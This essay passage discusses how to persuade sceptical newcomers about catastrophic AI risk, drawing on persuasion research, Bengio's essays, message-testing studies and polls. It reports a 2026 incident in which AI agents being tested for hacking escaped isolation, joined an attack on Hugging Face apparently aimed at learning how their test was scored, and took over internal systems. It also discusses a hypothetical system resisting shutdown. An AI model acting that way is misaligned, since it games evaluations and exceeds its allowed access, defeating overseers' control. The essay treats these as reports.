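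Even a correct average is a poor guide to any one conversation. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated that the next similar study of two-sided messages would probably find an effect between −0.277 and 0.273, so a two-sided message might easily do much better or much worse than a one-sided message. They also looked at 29 other choices that writers make, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. Few made much difference, and considering the audience or the kind of message barely helped to predict when they would. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the results from the soldiers, who were one audience hearing about one topic.

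The amount of evidence in a message had one of the larger effects in the review, at 0.225, and was one of only two choices whose range stayed above zero. A speaker with an hour to prepare would probably gain more from finding evidence than from deciding where to put the objections.

O'Keefe also found that refutational messages make their source more credible. In advertising, non-refutational messages also increase credibility, but they are no more or less persuasive than one-sided advertisements. People expect advertisers to hide a product's faults, so they are surprised when one admits a fault. On public issues, they may expect a speaker to cover both sides, and trust the speaker little more for doing so. A warning about AI could fall into either category. Someone who suspects that AI companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors may hear a company's warning as an advertisement,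 and be pleasantly surprised if it admits that an objection is strong.

An unanswered objection can lower a listener's belief in the speaker's claim in two ways. It may give the listener a new reason for doubt. And people who have a good reply usually give it, so silence suggests that the speaker doesn't have one.

Answering objections in advance may also help a belief withstand later attacks. McGuire (1961) had people read messages that either supported a belief or refuted objections to it. His research is the basis of inoculation theory, which holds that people resist an attack on a belief better if they have already seen weakened attacks and the replies to them. But McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anybody disputed, such as that it is good to brush your teeth. Making people resist arguments against toothbrushing is harmless, but a newcomer to AI risk may later hear a sceptic's argument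 that should change their mind. If a speaker has refuted only a weak version of that argument, the newcomer will be worse at judging it.

### What happened in the AI Impacts poll?

This research may explain the odd result in the first round of the AI Impacts polls, in which people mostly moved down after reading an argument followed by unanswered counterarguments. The text they read was a non-refutational two-sided message, a type that tends to persuade less.

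That explains the direction of the result but not its size. About 53% of people lowered their estimates in that round, compared with 15% in the main round, which had no counterarguments. If those had been two groups of equal size, the difference would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4, eight times the average penalty in O'Keefe's data. With so few people, chance could have exaggerated the difference. Listing objections at the end of a text also makes them more prominent than mentioning them in passing.

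A commenter on the AI Impacts post called the reversal "embarrassing (as a human)" and suspected that people respond to the "mere existence of a counterargument". The commenter proposed following each counterargument with a response, hoping to cancel this effect and leave only that of the argument itself. But the reversal isn't embarrassing if people were responding to good counterarguments.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by adding weak counterarguments and empty replies, such as a bare statement that researchers have considered the objection and rejected it. The table shows how each explanation predicts these additions would affect a reader's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, compared with reading the argument alone.

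| What follows the argument | If any counterargument lowers belief | If readers judge its quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A strong counterargument | Lower | Lower |
| A weak counterargument | Lower | About the same |
| A strong counterargument and a good reply | Mostly recovers | Mostly recovers |
| A strong counterargument and an empty reply | Mostly recovers | Stays lower |

The results in the second and fourth rows would show which explanation is right. If empty replies worked as well as good ones, the advantage that research has found for refutation in general might also come from having the last word rather than from being right.

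The experiment would need far more people than AI Impacts had. O'Keefe and Hoeken say a researcher needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 between two groups. That is 390 per group, so five groups, including one that reads only the argument, would need 1,950. Half of each group that sees a counterargument should see it before the argument for AI risk, in case people give more weight to whatever they read last. The Harvard event can't provide these comparisons because everyone in the audience heard both Soares's case and Kestin's objections.

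Researchers should also ask how far readers trust the writer, because trust and belief can move in opposite directions.

### Trusting the speaker and believing the claim

An honest concession about AI risk can make a listener think better of the speaker and also think catastrophe less likely. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon says "this operation fails about a third of the time" may reasonably come to trust the surgeon while becoming less confident in the operation.

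The extra trust has a use, because it makes the speaker's other statements more informative. Suppose one speaker tells you that every objection to AI risk fails. You would have heard that whether or not the objection in front of you was any good, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and you have learned nothing. A second speaker sometimes concedes. This speaker says that an objection fails 90% of the time when it really does fail, and 30% of the time when it is sound:

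0.9 / 0.3 = 3

If you first thought the objection was 50% likely to be sound, hearing the second speaker reject it should make you 75% confident that it fails. These figures are invented, but they show why a concession can be worth making even though it weakens the speaker's case on one point.

Experiments on other topics suggest that it is easier to make people more open to opposing views than to change their beliefs. Xu and Petty found that people with strong or moral attitudes said they were more open to opposing views after a message that acknowledged their own position, but their attitudes did not change in the same way. Other researchers studied 1,124 supporters of homeopathy. Presenting the scientific consensus that homeopathy works no better than a placebo changed no more beliefs overall when the message also included isolated studies that seemed to support it.

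The order of the information seemed to matter in the first two of the three homeopathy experiments. People who read the supportive studies first reported more trust in homeopathy research when asked halfway through, and were then more likely to accept its overall conclusion. The effect disappeared when the researchers left out the halfway question, so people had probably felt bound by the answer they had just given. A speaker could copy this by getting a newcomer to praise AI researchers before explaining what those researchers fear. But that would rely on the newcomer's wish to look consistent instead of giving them a reason, which is a poor way to change anyone's mind about a disputed claim.

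### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The best experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty does little harm when speakers say how unsure they are, although advocates often worry that nobody will listen to them if they admit to being unsure.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, which added uncertainty to short news texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. Giving the uncertainty as a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. People's existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. This is encouraging for anyone addressing sceptics, who might be expected to react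 more strongly to any admission of doubt.

Later work measured trust in a number separately from trust in its source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it did not affect their trust in the source.

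People can react to the same statement in opposite ways, which an average can hide. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, early research on environmental health risks found that most people took a range as a sign of government honesty. In a follow-up, as many people disagreed as agreed that a range was a sign of honesty, and about a third thought it made the government seem less competent. A later analysis of several studies found that between 25% and 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of the opposite. A speaker who gives a range to 50 newcomers can therefore expect a few of them to think less of the speaker.

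Education may matter too. The same review describes focus groups in which women discussed a graph of how much screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. The graph's margin of error confused the less-educated women and reduced their trust in the information, while the better-educated women mostly wanted to see it. The groups were small, so this difference might not appear in larger ones, but it is a good reason to explain a range in words as well as show it.

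All of this evidence is about statistics that people could, in principle, measure more precisely. A range for unemployment might run from 3.8% to 4.2%. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk run from far below 1% to above 50%, and no survey could narrow them in the same way. A newcomer who hears that range might correctly conclude that the speaker doesn't know how large the risk is, but the speaker can still explain what the estimates depend on.

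Studies of intellectual humility, which means recognising that your own beliefs may be wrong, deal more directly with the speaker. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research* (2024), Koetke, Schumann and colleagues ran five studies with 2,034 people. Unlike in the surgeon's case, people both trusted a scientist more and were more inclined to believe the research when the scientist was described as high rather than low in intellectual humility.

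The difference is probably that the humble scientist was open to being wrong in general, while the surgeon admitted a specific weakness. Part of the effect could also be a penalty for arrogance, because the humble scientist was compared with one low in humility. Describing somebody as humble is also different from a speaker saying "I might be wrong about this", which a suspicious listener could take as a pose.

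Together, these studies suggest that candour damages trust least when it is specific. If a speaker says, "I think the chance is somewhere between 2% and 20%, mostly because I don't know how well people will be able to check these systems", listeners learn what the doubt is about. "Of course, nobody knows" could be said about anything, so listeners have to guess whether the speaker is hiding ignorance or just being polite.

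### Does Bengio's essay concede anything?

In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio wrote a dialogue between someone who thinks there is no need to worry and someone who is concerned. He suggested that readers estimate some of the probabilities before and after reading it, which lets them notice if their estimates have gone down. But Bengio wrote both parts, and the concerned person always answers last.

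In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio replies to thirteen objections and concedes something to several of them. The table gives the clearest examples.

| Objection | What Bengio grants | Why he is still worried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI is decades away | The dialogue systems of 2024 reason and plan less well than people do, and progress could stall | It could also come soon, and laws and treaties take years |
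| Treaties will not work | Software is easy to change and hide, which makes cheating hard to detect | Few companies make the chips, so governments could track those |
| Open release of AI models is the solution | For now, open release may do safety more good than harm | Nobody can repair a more dangerous model after its release |
| Nobody has reliable numbers | There is no quantitative model, and expert polls alone should not decide policy | The polls still carry information, and the harm could be enormous |

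These are real concessions, and the one about open release seems to have been hard for Bengio, who describes whether sharing knowledge is always good as a painful question. But two of the four are about policy, and a sceptic could accept both of his replies there and still think catastrophe very unlikely. On whether AI systems would have dangerous goals, he mainly concedes that scientists disagree.

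Bengio also never says in the essay that an objection lowered his own estimate of the risk, and he doesn't give an estimate that readers could compare with an earlier one. He holds that people need very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about, and that most objections fall far short of it. This is a reasonable reply to someone who is certain that AI is safe, but a weaker one to the careful sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, who had thought about the arguments for weeks and put the risk at around 0.1%, not zero.

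The essay could lose a sceptic's trust where Bengio writes that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and from lobbyists who stand to profit. That may be true, and a newcomer is entitled to know it, but it doesn't help a reader who has no money in AI and shares the worry about delaying new medicines. Bengio answers the argument itself better when he says that we could accept a cure for cancer coming a little later if the delay made it much less likely that everyone would die.

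So the essay mostly refutes objections, with some concessions on minor points. That isn't dishonest, because someone who has examined an objection and found it weak should say so, and inventing a concession would be worse than leaving one out. But Bengio doesn't say which objection he finds hardest to answer, and a sceptic could fairly want to know.

One of his concessions, about reasoning and planning, is also out of date. AI systems now work through programming tasks that take hours, so a sceptic who still relied on that concession would be judging AI by the systems of 2024. Anyone who concedes a point about current AI should say when it was true.

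In a talk called *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio admits that he already knew some of the arguments about AI safety from books and conversations but didn't take them seriously. He changed his mind after he saw from ChatGPT how fast AI was moving and began to think about the future of his children and grandchild. A newcomer may trust him more for admitting this. The admission is also awkward for anyone who relies on argument to persuade people, because the arguments he knew hadn't convinced him, though he was one of the people best able to follow them.

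### Four replies to "we can just turn it off"

A speaker who expects this objection could leave out the off switch and describe only how an AI system might gain money, computers and influence. Listeners who are already thinking about the switch will wonder whether the speaker has considered it. Leaving it out might work in a short text for people who already agree, as the one-sided approach did in the radio programme, but it probably won't work in a conversation with a sceptic.

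Mentioning an objection without answering it is quick, but it is probably the least persuasive way to handle it. If a speaker says, "Some people say we could just turn it off, but a lot of experts are still worried," a listener who hadn't thought of the off switch now has a good objection and no reply to it. The listener may also wonder why the experts are worried.

A good answer to "just unplug it" is that turning a system off only works if people notice the problem in time, know where all the copies are and are willing to lose whatever the system was doing for them. A capable system could make each of those harder. Bengio's essay gives a more drastic version, in which a system that wants to preserve itself might control people or get rid of them so that nobody could switch it off. That version depends on the system having such a goal, which many sceptics doubt, so it works better after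 step 3 of the argument than as an immediate reply to someone who suggests unplugging the system.

Both answers can leave the impression that off switches don't work, which is false for most of today's systems. A speaker who concedes this would begin by saying, "I think you're mostly right about the systems we have now. Companies can shut their models down, and in July 2026 OpenAI contained the agents that had broken into another company. Outside laboratory tests, I don't know of a case where people seriously tried to switch an AI system off and couldn't."

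Then the speaker explains why they are still worried: "But OpenAI contained them about a week after the attack ended. I'm worried about a system that nobody suspects, or one that a hospital needs so badly that nobody dares to stop it. I'd be less worried if companies kept track of every copy and regularly practised shutting their systems down."

The last sentence is valuable because it names something that would change the speaker's mind. The listener can ask whether companies already do this, which is a question that evidence could answer. If the speaker only explains why the listener is wrong, the two of them have less to discuss.

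The concession is the longest of the four responses, and a listener in a hurry may remember only "you're mostly right". If the studies of two-sided messages apply here, answering the objection should persuade slightly more people than ignoring it, and ignoring it should persuade slightly more than mentioning it without an answer. The studies don't clearly show where conceding ranks, and it might persuade fewer people than a confident answer. But it would still give listeners the most accurate picture, since the off switch is a good safeguard today and a doubtful one against systems that people can't check.

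### When is a concession honest?

If admitting a weakness makes people trust you, someone can admit one just to gain trust, whatever they really think. *Potential Conflicts between Normatively-Responsible Advocacy and Successful Social Influence* (2007) concludes from research on persuasion that the practices that persuade people may not be entirely compatible with the ones an advocate ought to use.

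A speaker who says "that's a strong objection" tells the listener that they have weighed it and found that it counts against the claim. If they say this only because it sounds disarming, they are deceiving the listener about their own reasoning. Even if the objection is strong, a speaker who never considered its strength, and would have said the same about any other objection, has misled the listener about why they said it.

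A sincere concession may require speakers to change their own estimate. Take someone who gives each of the five steps in the argument an 80% chance, and so puts the whole chain at about 33%. A sceptic persuades them that people would be better at shutting down a misbehaving system than they had assumed, and they lower step 4 to 50%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 20%

If they tell the sceptic "good point" and go on saying 33% to the next audience, they haven't really conceded anything.

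A speaker who concedes an objection doesn't always have to lower their estimate, because they may already have taken the objection into account, but then they should be able to say how. The same person might explain that their 33% includes a one-in-five chance that correction works, and that without that chance they would say 41% (0.8⁴). Someone who can't say what their estimate would have been without the objection probably never included it.

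Listeners can't read a speaker's mind, but they can look for signs that a concession is tactical. A tactical speaker tends to concede small points, for instance that AI is useful in medicine, and keep quiet about the objection they find hardest. They may also concede things to sceptics that they would never say to people who share their worries. An advocate who tells newcomers that the evidence for lasting goals in AI systems is thin should be willing to write the same thing in an appeal to donors.

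The same standard applies to sceptics. A sceptic who dismissed the risk because they expected slow AI progress, and who now admits that progress has been much faster than they expected, has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. If they keep the old estimate, they should explain to the other person what it is now based on.

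## Should one begin with extinction, with nearer harms or with recorded incidents?

A speaker who is ready to concede a good objection still has to decide what to say first. They could open in one of three ways:

- With extinction: "I think there's a real chance that AI will kill everyone."
- With nearer harms: "AI is already replacing some workers, and I worry about what chatbots do to children."
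- With a recorded incident: "In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test and broke into another company."

Researchers have tested all three kinds of message, but there seems to be no published experiment that gave sceptical newcomers the same case for catastrophic AI risk with different openings. The existing tests also measured different things, such as what people say would make them sign a petition or how dangerous they think AI is, and an opening could do well on one measure but badly on another.

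### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which themes would get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

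Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand rules on AI, including rules against catastrophic risks, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. The result goes against their own experience, although Seismic's earlier research had pointed to jobs and children as promising themes.

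The scores are only relative, because one message in every set of four has to be the least motivating, even if all four would get the person to sign. The test also didn't measure belief, since someone might sign a petition about jobs without thinking AI is very dangerous. Nobody in the test heard about jobs first and extinction afterwards, so it can't show whether the first message prepares people for the second.

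Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, a single-sentence story about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Three different sentences about extinction might have scored better or worse.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which suggests that people don't reject a message just because it describes a huge disaster. The difference may be that a person with a weapon is easier to picture than a machine that nobody can correct. That would fit the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents doing so.

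Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result on existential risk. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and did affect public opinion. They attribute its effect to viewers knowing about Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering the Second World War. If they are right, the third reason matters more than the first, because the film affected opinion even though it was a strong reminder of death.

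### Does worry about jobs lead to action?

The plan behind the study is to mobilise people over jobs and children, then use that pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that such a campaign could end with only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

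Their own focus groups raise another doubt. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely thought of the risk to their own job as political and often believed it was up to them to retrain.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician warning that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or no statement.

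Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The warning raised this share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on whether people were willing to sign a petition. When researchers followed up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the statements no longer detectably affected the policies people wanted.

The study also found that people often didn't do what they said they would. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of the petitions on offer, but about 3% did. Trippenbach and colleagues asked only about intentions, so their ranking may not match what people would do. Battiston and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed, and a politician's speech may put people off in a way that a friend's worry about work does not. Still, worries about work did best in the American test, and in the petition study they changed opinions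 for a while without producing more signatures.

### Saying it outright

Nate Soares, who heads MIRI and spoke at the Harvard event, argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear extinction should say so. He thinks listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the worry teaches them to treat it as shameful.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which a speaker can do politely. The discussion under it gives examples. Saying "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" is courageous if the speaker believes it. Speakers fall short if they fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but say only that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. They also fall short if they think the danger is substantial but ask people to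 care "even if" the chance is tiny. To a sceptic, this second appeal sounds like Pascal's mugging.

Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they weren't. The legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that even this mild bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too mild to make sense, because people who believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners can tell when something is "fishy". He admits that the veto fits both views equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

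Soares puts more weight on the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Soares acknowledges that the rest of the evidence was filtered. Few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment.

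Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title, and it counts against the idea that blunt warnings always put serious people off. But there was no milder version of the book to compare it with. National security professionals think about disasters for a living, so they may be harder to put off than a nurse who uses a chatbot to draft letters.

Later reports from Washington have the same limitation. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says the book convinced Representative Greg Casar. He also quotes Soares on a recent meeting that began with one member of Congress and drew in about six, who asked how much time was left and what to do. That is a big change from the silence of 2025, but it came after the attack on Hugging Face and a widely read resignation from Anthropic, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the blunt message alone.

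One reply to Soares is that bold claims invite ridicule. A commenter on his essay agreed that people worried about AI can lose the argument this way, because a confident claim attracts mockery and makes powerful enemies. But the commenter added that the argument may never take place if politicians think the logic is probably right but don't want to go first. The commenter thought boldness was worth the greater risk of losing the argument because it makes the argument more likely to happen.

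Beginning with extinction may be worthwhile in politics, where the usual problem is getting anyone's attention. In a conversation the newcomer is already listening, so a bold opening helps less, while ridicule does just as much harm.

Other commenters accepted the general advice but changed the details. One pointed out that the claim a person states without embarrassment could be that the threat is real and society should do more about it, if that is what they think, rather than that everyone will die. Another said it is annoying when people treat a disputed claim as obvious, because the listener wonders whether the speaker takes them for an idiot. They try to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". A third noticed that the speaker in each of Soares's good examples says "I think" or something similar, which leaves the listener free to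 disagree, while the speaker in the bad ones tells the listener what to believe.

By that standard, Soares gives one piece of bad advice, which is to ask a dismissive person what they know that the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies don't. A newcomer could answer by naming LeCun, and one who couldn't would lose an argument about credentials without learning anything about AI.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

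Critics also object that opening with extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

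Three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks and the third's were about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
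| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect is small, but it was measured in large samples with a control group, which most studies of AI arguments lack.

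The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and after they corrected for that, the drop just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). It may also reflect contrast more than distraction, since losing a job sounds less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Study 3 repeated the question and found no drop. Its margin of error is roughly 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 would be hard to reconcile with its result.

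Some people draw a stronger conclusion, as in the blog post titled *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*. If the two worries were complements, reading about extinction would make people more concerned about present harms. The first study found such a rise, but in the third it was no longer significant after correction. The evidence fits better with the view that reading about extinction neither helps nor harms concern about present harms. The post does make a fair point that Hoes is unlikely to have been looking for a finding that would please people who believe in the extinction scenario, since she called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

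The experiments measure what individuals think straight after reading. Critics are often more worried about what governments, funders and newspapers do with limited time and money. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Critics argue, in part, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear. It takes more seriously the worry that technology executives could use talk of extinction to argue that they should regulate themselves.

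The individual result is the relevant one for a single conversation, and it gives a speaker little reason to fear that talking about extinction will make people care less about present harms. Anyone who wants to start with jobs has more reason to ask the opposite question, whether reading about immediate harms makes a catastrophe seem more likely. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't discuss this, but one of their groups read only about immediate harms and their data are public, so somebody could check.

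### Starting with something that happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

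Engagious, a research firm, was testing messages about AI risk at the time. It ran two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they hear it. Engagious didn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants in its summary.

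In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three company heads' warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard. Many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

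The order that Engagious recommends has four parts:

1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The attack on Hugging Face.
3. Future catastrophes, beginning with people who use AI to cause harm or gain power and ending with AI as a threat by itself.
4. Government measures, such as safety tests, incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

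Engagious had expected to need the first and third parts. It hadn't expected to need a real example between them.

This is useful evidence that an incident can do what famous names can't, especially for conservatives. It is weak evidence for the order, because Engagious describes no groups that heard the parts in a different sequence. The attack might have worked just as well at the start. The second script also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Either change could account for some of the improvement.

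Beginning with nearer harms can fail, because newcomers can check a claim about present harm against their own lives and may find that it doesn't match. The claim that AI makes people "dumber" failed because people who used AI didn't think it was making them stupid.

In The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, a staff member of the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about public issues, objects that politicians telling the Hugging Face story talk about "rogue agents" with motives, like characters in *Terminator 2*. The writer argues that this leads to proposals to keep the agents out or punish them, when the target should be the companies that make them. The writer also argues that talk of an unavoidable apocalypse makes regulation seem pointless. The writer's advice to say who built and ran the system is sound and has no drawbacks. But film comparisons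 don't always make people give up, since Engagious's participants brought up *Terminator* themselves and still accepted specific regulations.

Speakers also have to describe an incident accurately, and what is known about it can change. Engagious finished its tests before METR published its findings. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had coordinated and taken over some of its internal systems weeks before the attack. A speaker who learned the story in August and never checked it again would give an incomplete account.

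An opening like this suits listeners who start out thinking AI risk is unlikely, since they may be moved more by evidence than by argument, but it supports only part of the case. The attack shows that agents can work together in ways their developer didn't intend and get past the developer's barriers. A newcomer would be wrong to conclude that *Terminator* has come true, because there is no evidence from the attack that the agents had lasting goals or could have harmed people on a large scale.

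### Did concern rise after the incidents of 2026?

If incidents persuade people, concern should have risen after July 2026. Testing this requires polls that asked the same question before and after that month. The Blaze reports that 48% of Americans in Politico's September poll wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, but that is a single poll, taken when the subject was all over the news.

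Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best data from repeated questions, because 1,241 of its roughly 1,300 respondents took part in both surveys. The table also includes a less detailed comparison by Gallup, which the writer in The Contrarian cites. The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness figure also rose between its last two surveys.

| Answer | Earlier | Later |
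| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9%, February–March 2026 | 39.5%, June–July 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65.4%, February–March 2026 | 67.9%, June–July 2026 |
| Opposes new data centres nearby (Annenberg) | 48.9%, February–March 2026 | 60.6%, June–July 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 27%, 2024 | 47%, latest |

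Of the changes between the Annenberg surveys, only the one on data centres is larger than chance would easily produce. The second survey ended on 19 July, before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack, so it is mainly useful as a baseline. If Annenberg surveyed the same people again, it would have a good chance of detecting a change of about five percentage points in the share who expect AI to do harm.

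The data-centre result also bears on the hope that nearer worries will grow into larger ones. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months, yet people became no more pessimistic about AI's overall impact. Perhaps opponents were thinking of noise and electricity bills. Holzman's *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers* includes a different explanation from Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance, a political group allied with the Democrats. She says that voters were most opposed to data centres built for AI, and that they were angry partly about who gets to make the decisions. Even if she is right, resenting powerful companies is very different from believing that AI could escape human control.

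The sharpest rise after July is in how much people care about AI as a political issue. Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that this concern grew as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat" to humanity's survival. The post gives no earlier figure, so this doesn't show a rise, and it is easy to agree that AI likely "could" pose a threat.

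Zvi connects the surge with the attack but thinks the tipping point was the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The timing fits the resignation better, or at least the news coverage around it. Most of Engagious's participants still hadn't heard of the attack in August, so it can't have changed many minds by then.

The rise had other possible causes too. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. The Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026) describes how President Trump dismissed the worry as a "hoax", which may have made some of his opponents more concerned and some of his supporters less so. The midterm elections were also approaching, and campaigns were spending money on AI as an issue. Coxon's warning was a blunt statement about extinction,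 while the attack was a recorded incident, so anyone who credits the rise to one kind of opening has to rule out the other.

A pollster could make some progress by asking people whether they had heard of the attack, Coxon or both, and comparing how each group's answers had changed since before July. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who follow the news closely differ from those who don't, but it would be better than a national average.

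### Is it honest to start with the milder claim?

Commenters argued about where to begin under Gates and Burns's post on which introductions to AI safety appealed most to machine-learning researchers. One suggested making the argument as uncontroversial as possible at first, so that it fits what the person already believes and they begin to see its implications for themselves. They might then be more receptive to arguments about extinction risk a few months or a year later.

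Another commenter was alarmed, partly because the suggestion had originally mentioned propaganda. This commenter replied that people should choose arguments because they are true, and that the proposed method was "symmetric", meaning it would work just as well for a false claim. On this view, people should stop using the case for AI risk if it would be just as persuasive were it false.

The first commenter replied that nobody had suggested saying anything false, and that they would be happy for a sceptic to use the same approach on them. They thought pushing someone straight to a conclusion was more worrying than suggesting a topic to think about, which leaves the other person free to decide that you are wrong.

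The objection about symmetry is weaker than it seems. Opening with extinction is symmetric too, since someone with a false theory can be as blunt as Soares. The choice of opening is never evidence for what follows, and teachers start with the easy part of a subject without deceiving anyone. But the sceptic's permission doesn't fully justify a gradual approach, because a newcomer may not notice it, while someone who has thought about persuasion for years can recognise it and allow for it.

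The objection is much stronger when applied to a speaker's choice of arguments. The essay series that Gates and Burns's researchers liked best barely mentions alignment, and one commenter guessed that a typical reader would carry on with their career unaffected. A speaker who keeps only what listeners like could end up with a pleasant talk that no longer contains the claim.

Engagious's order avoids this, because the listener hears about AI as a threat to humanity before being asked to support anything. But the firm describes the first part as a way to gain credibility, which the speaker then uses to introduce catastrophic risks. Being right about jobs shows that a speaker has paid attention to AI, but it is little evidence that they are right about extinction, and they shouldn't let a listener think otherwise.

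The strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues raises a harder problem, because a parent could join a campaign about chatbots and children without ever learning that its organisers' larger aim was to prevent human extinction. They have published their reasoning, but few parents will read it. The researchers also recommend relying on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that a widely reported suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but still treat this as a reason to tell such stories. An honest speaker can tell the story, but should also say how rare such cases are, or that nobody knows.

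These campaigns may lose very few supporters by being open about their larger worries. In Engagious's first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, an organiser could say, "I'm also worried about something much bigger, and I'll tell you about it if you like, but you don't have to agree with me to want this law."

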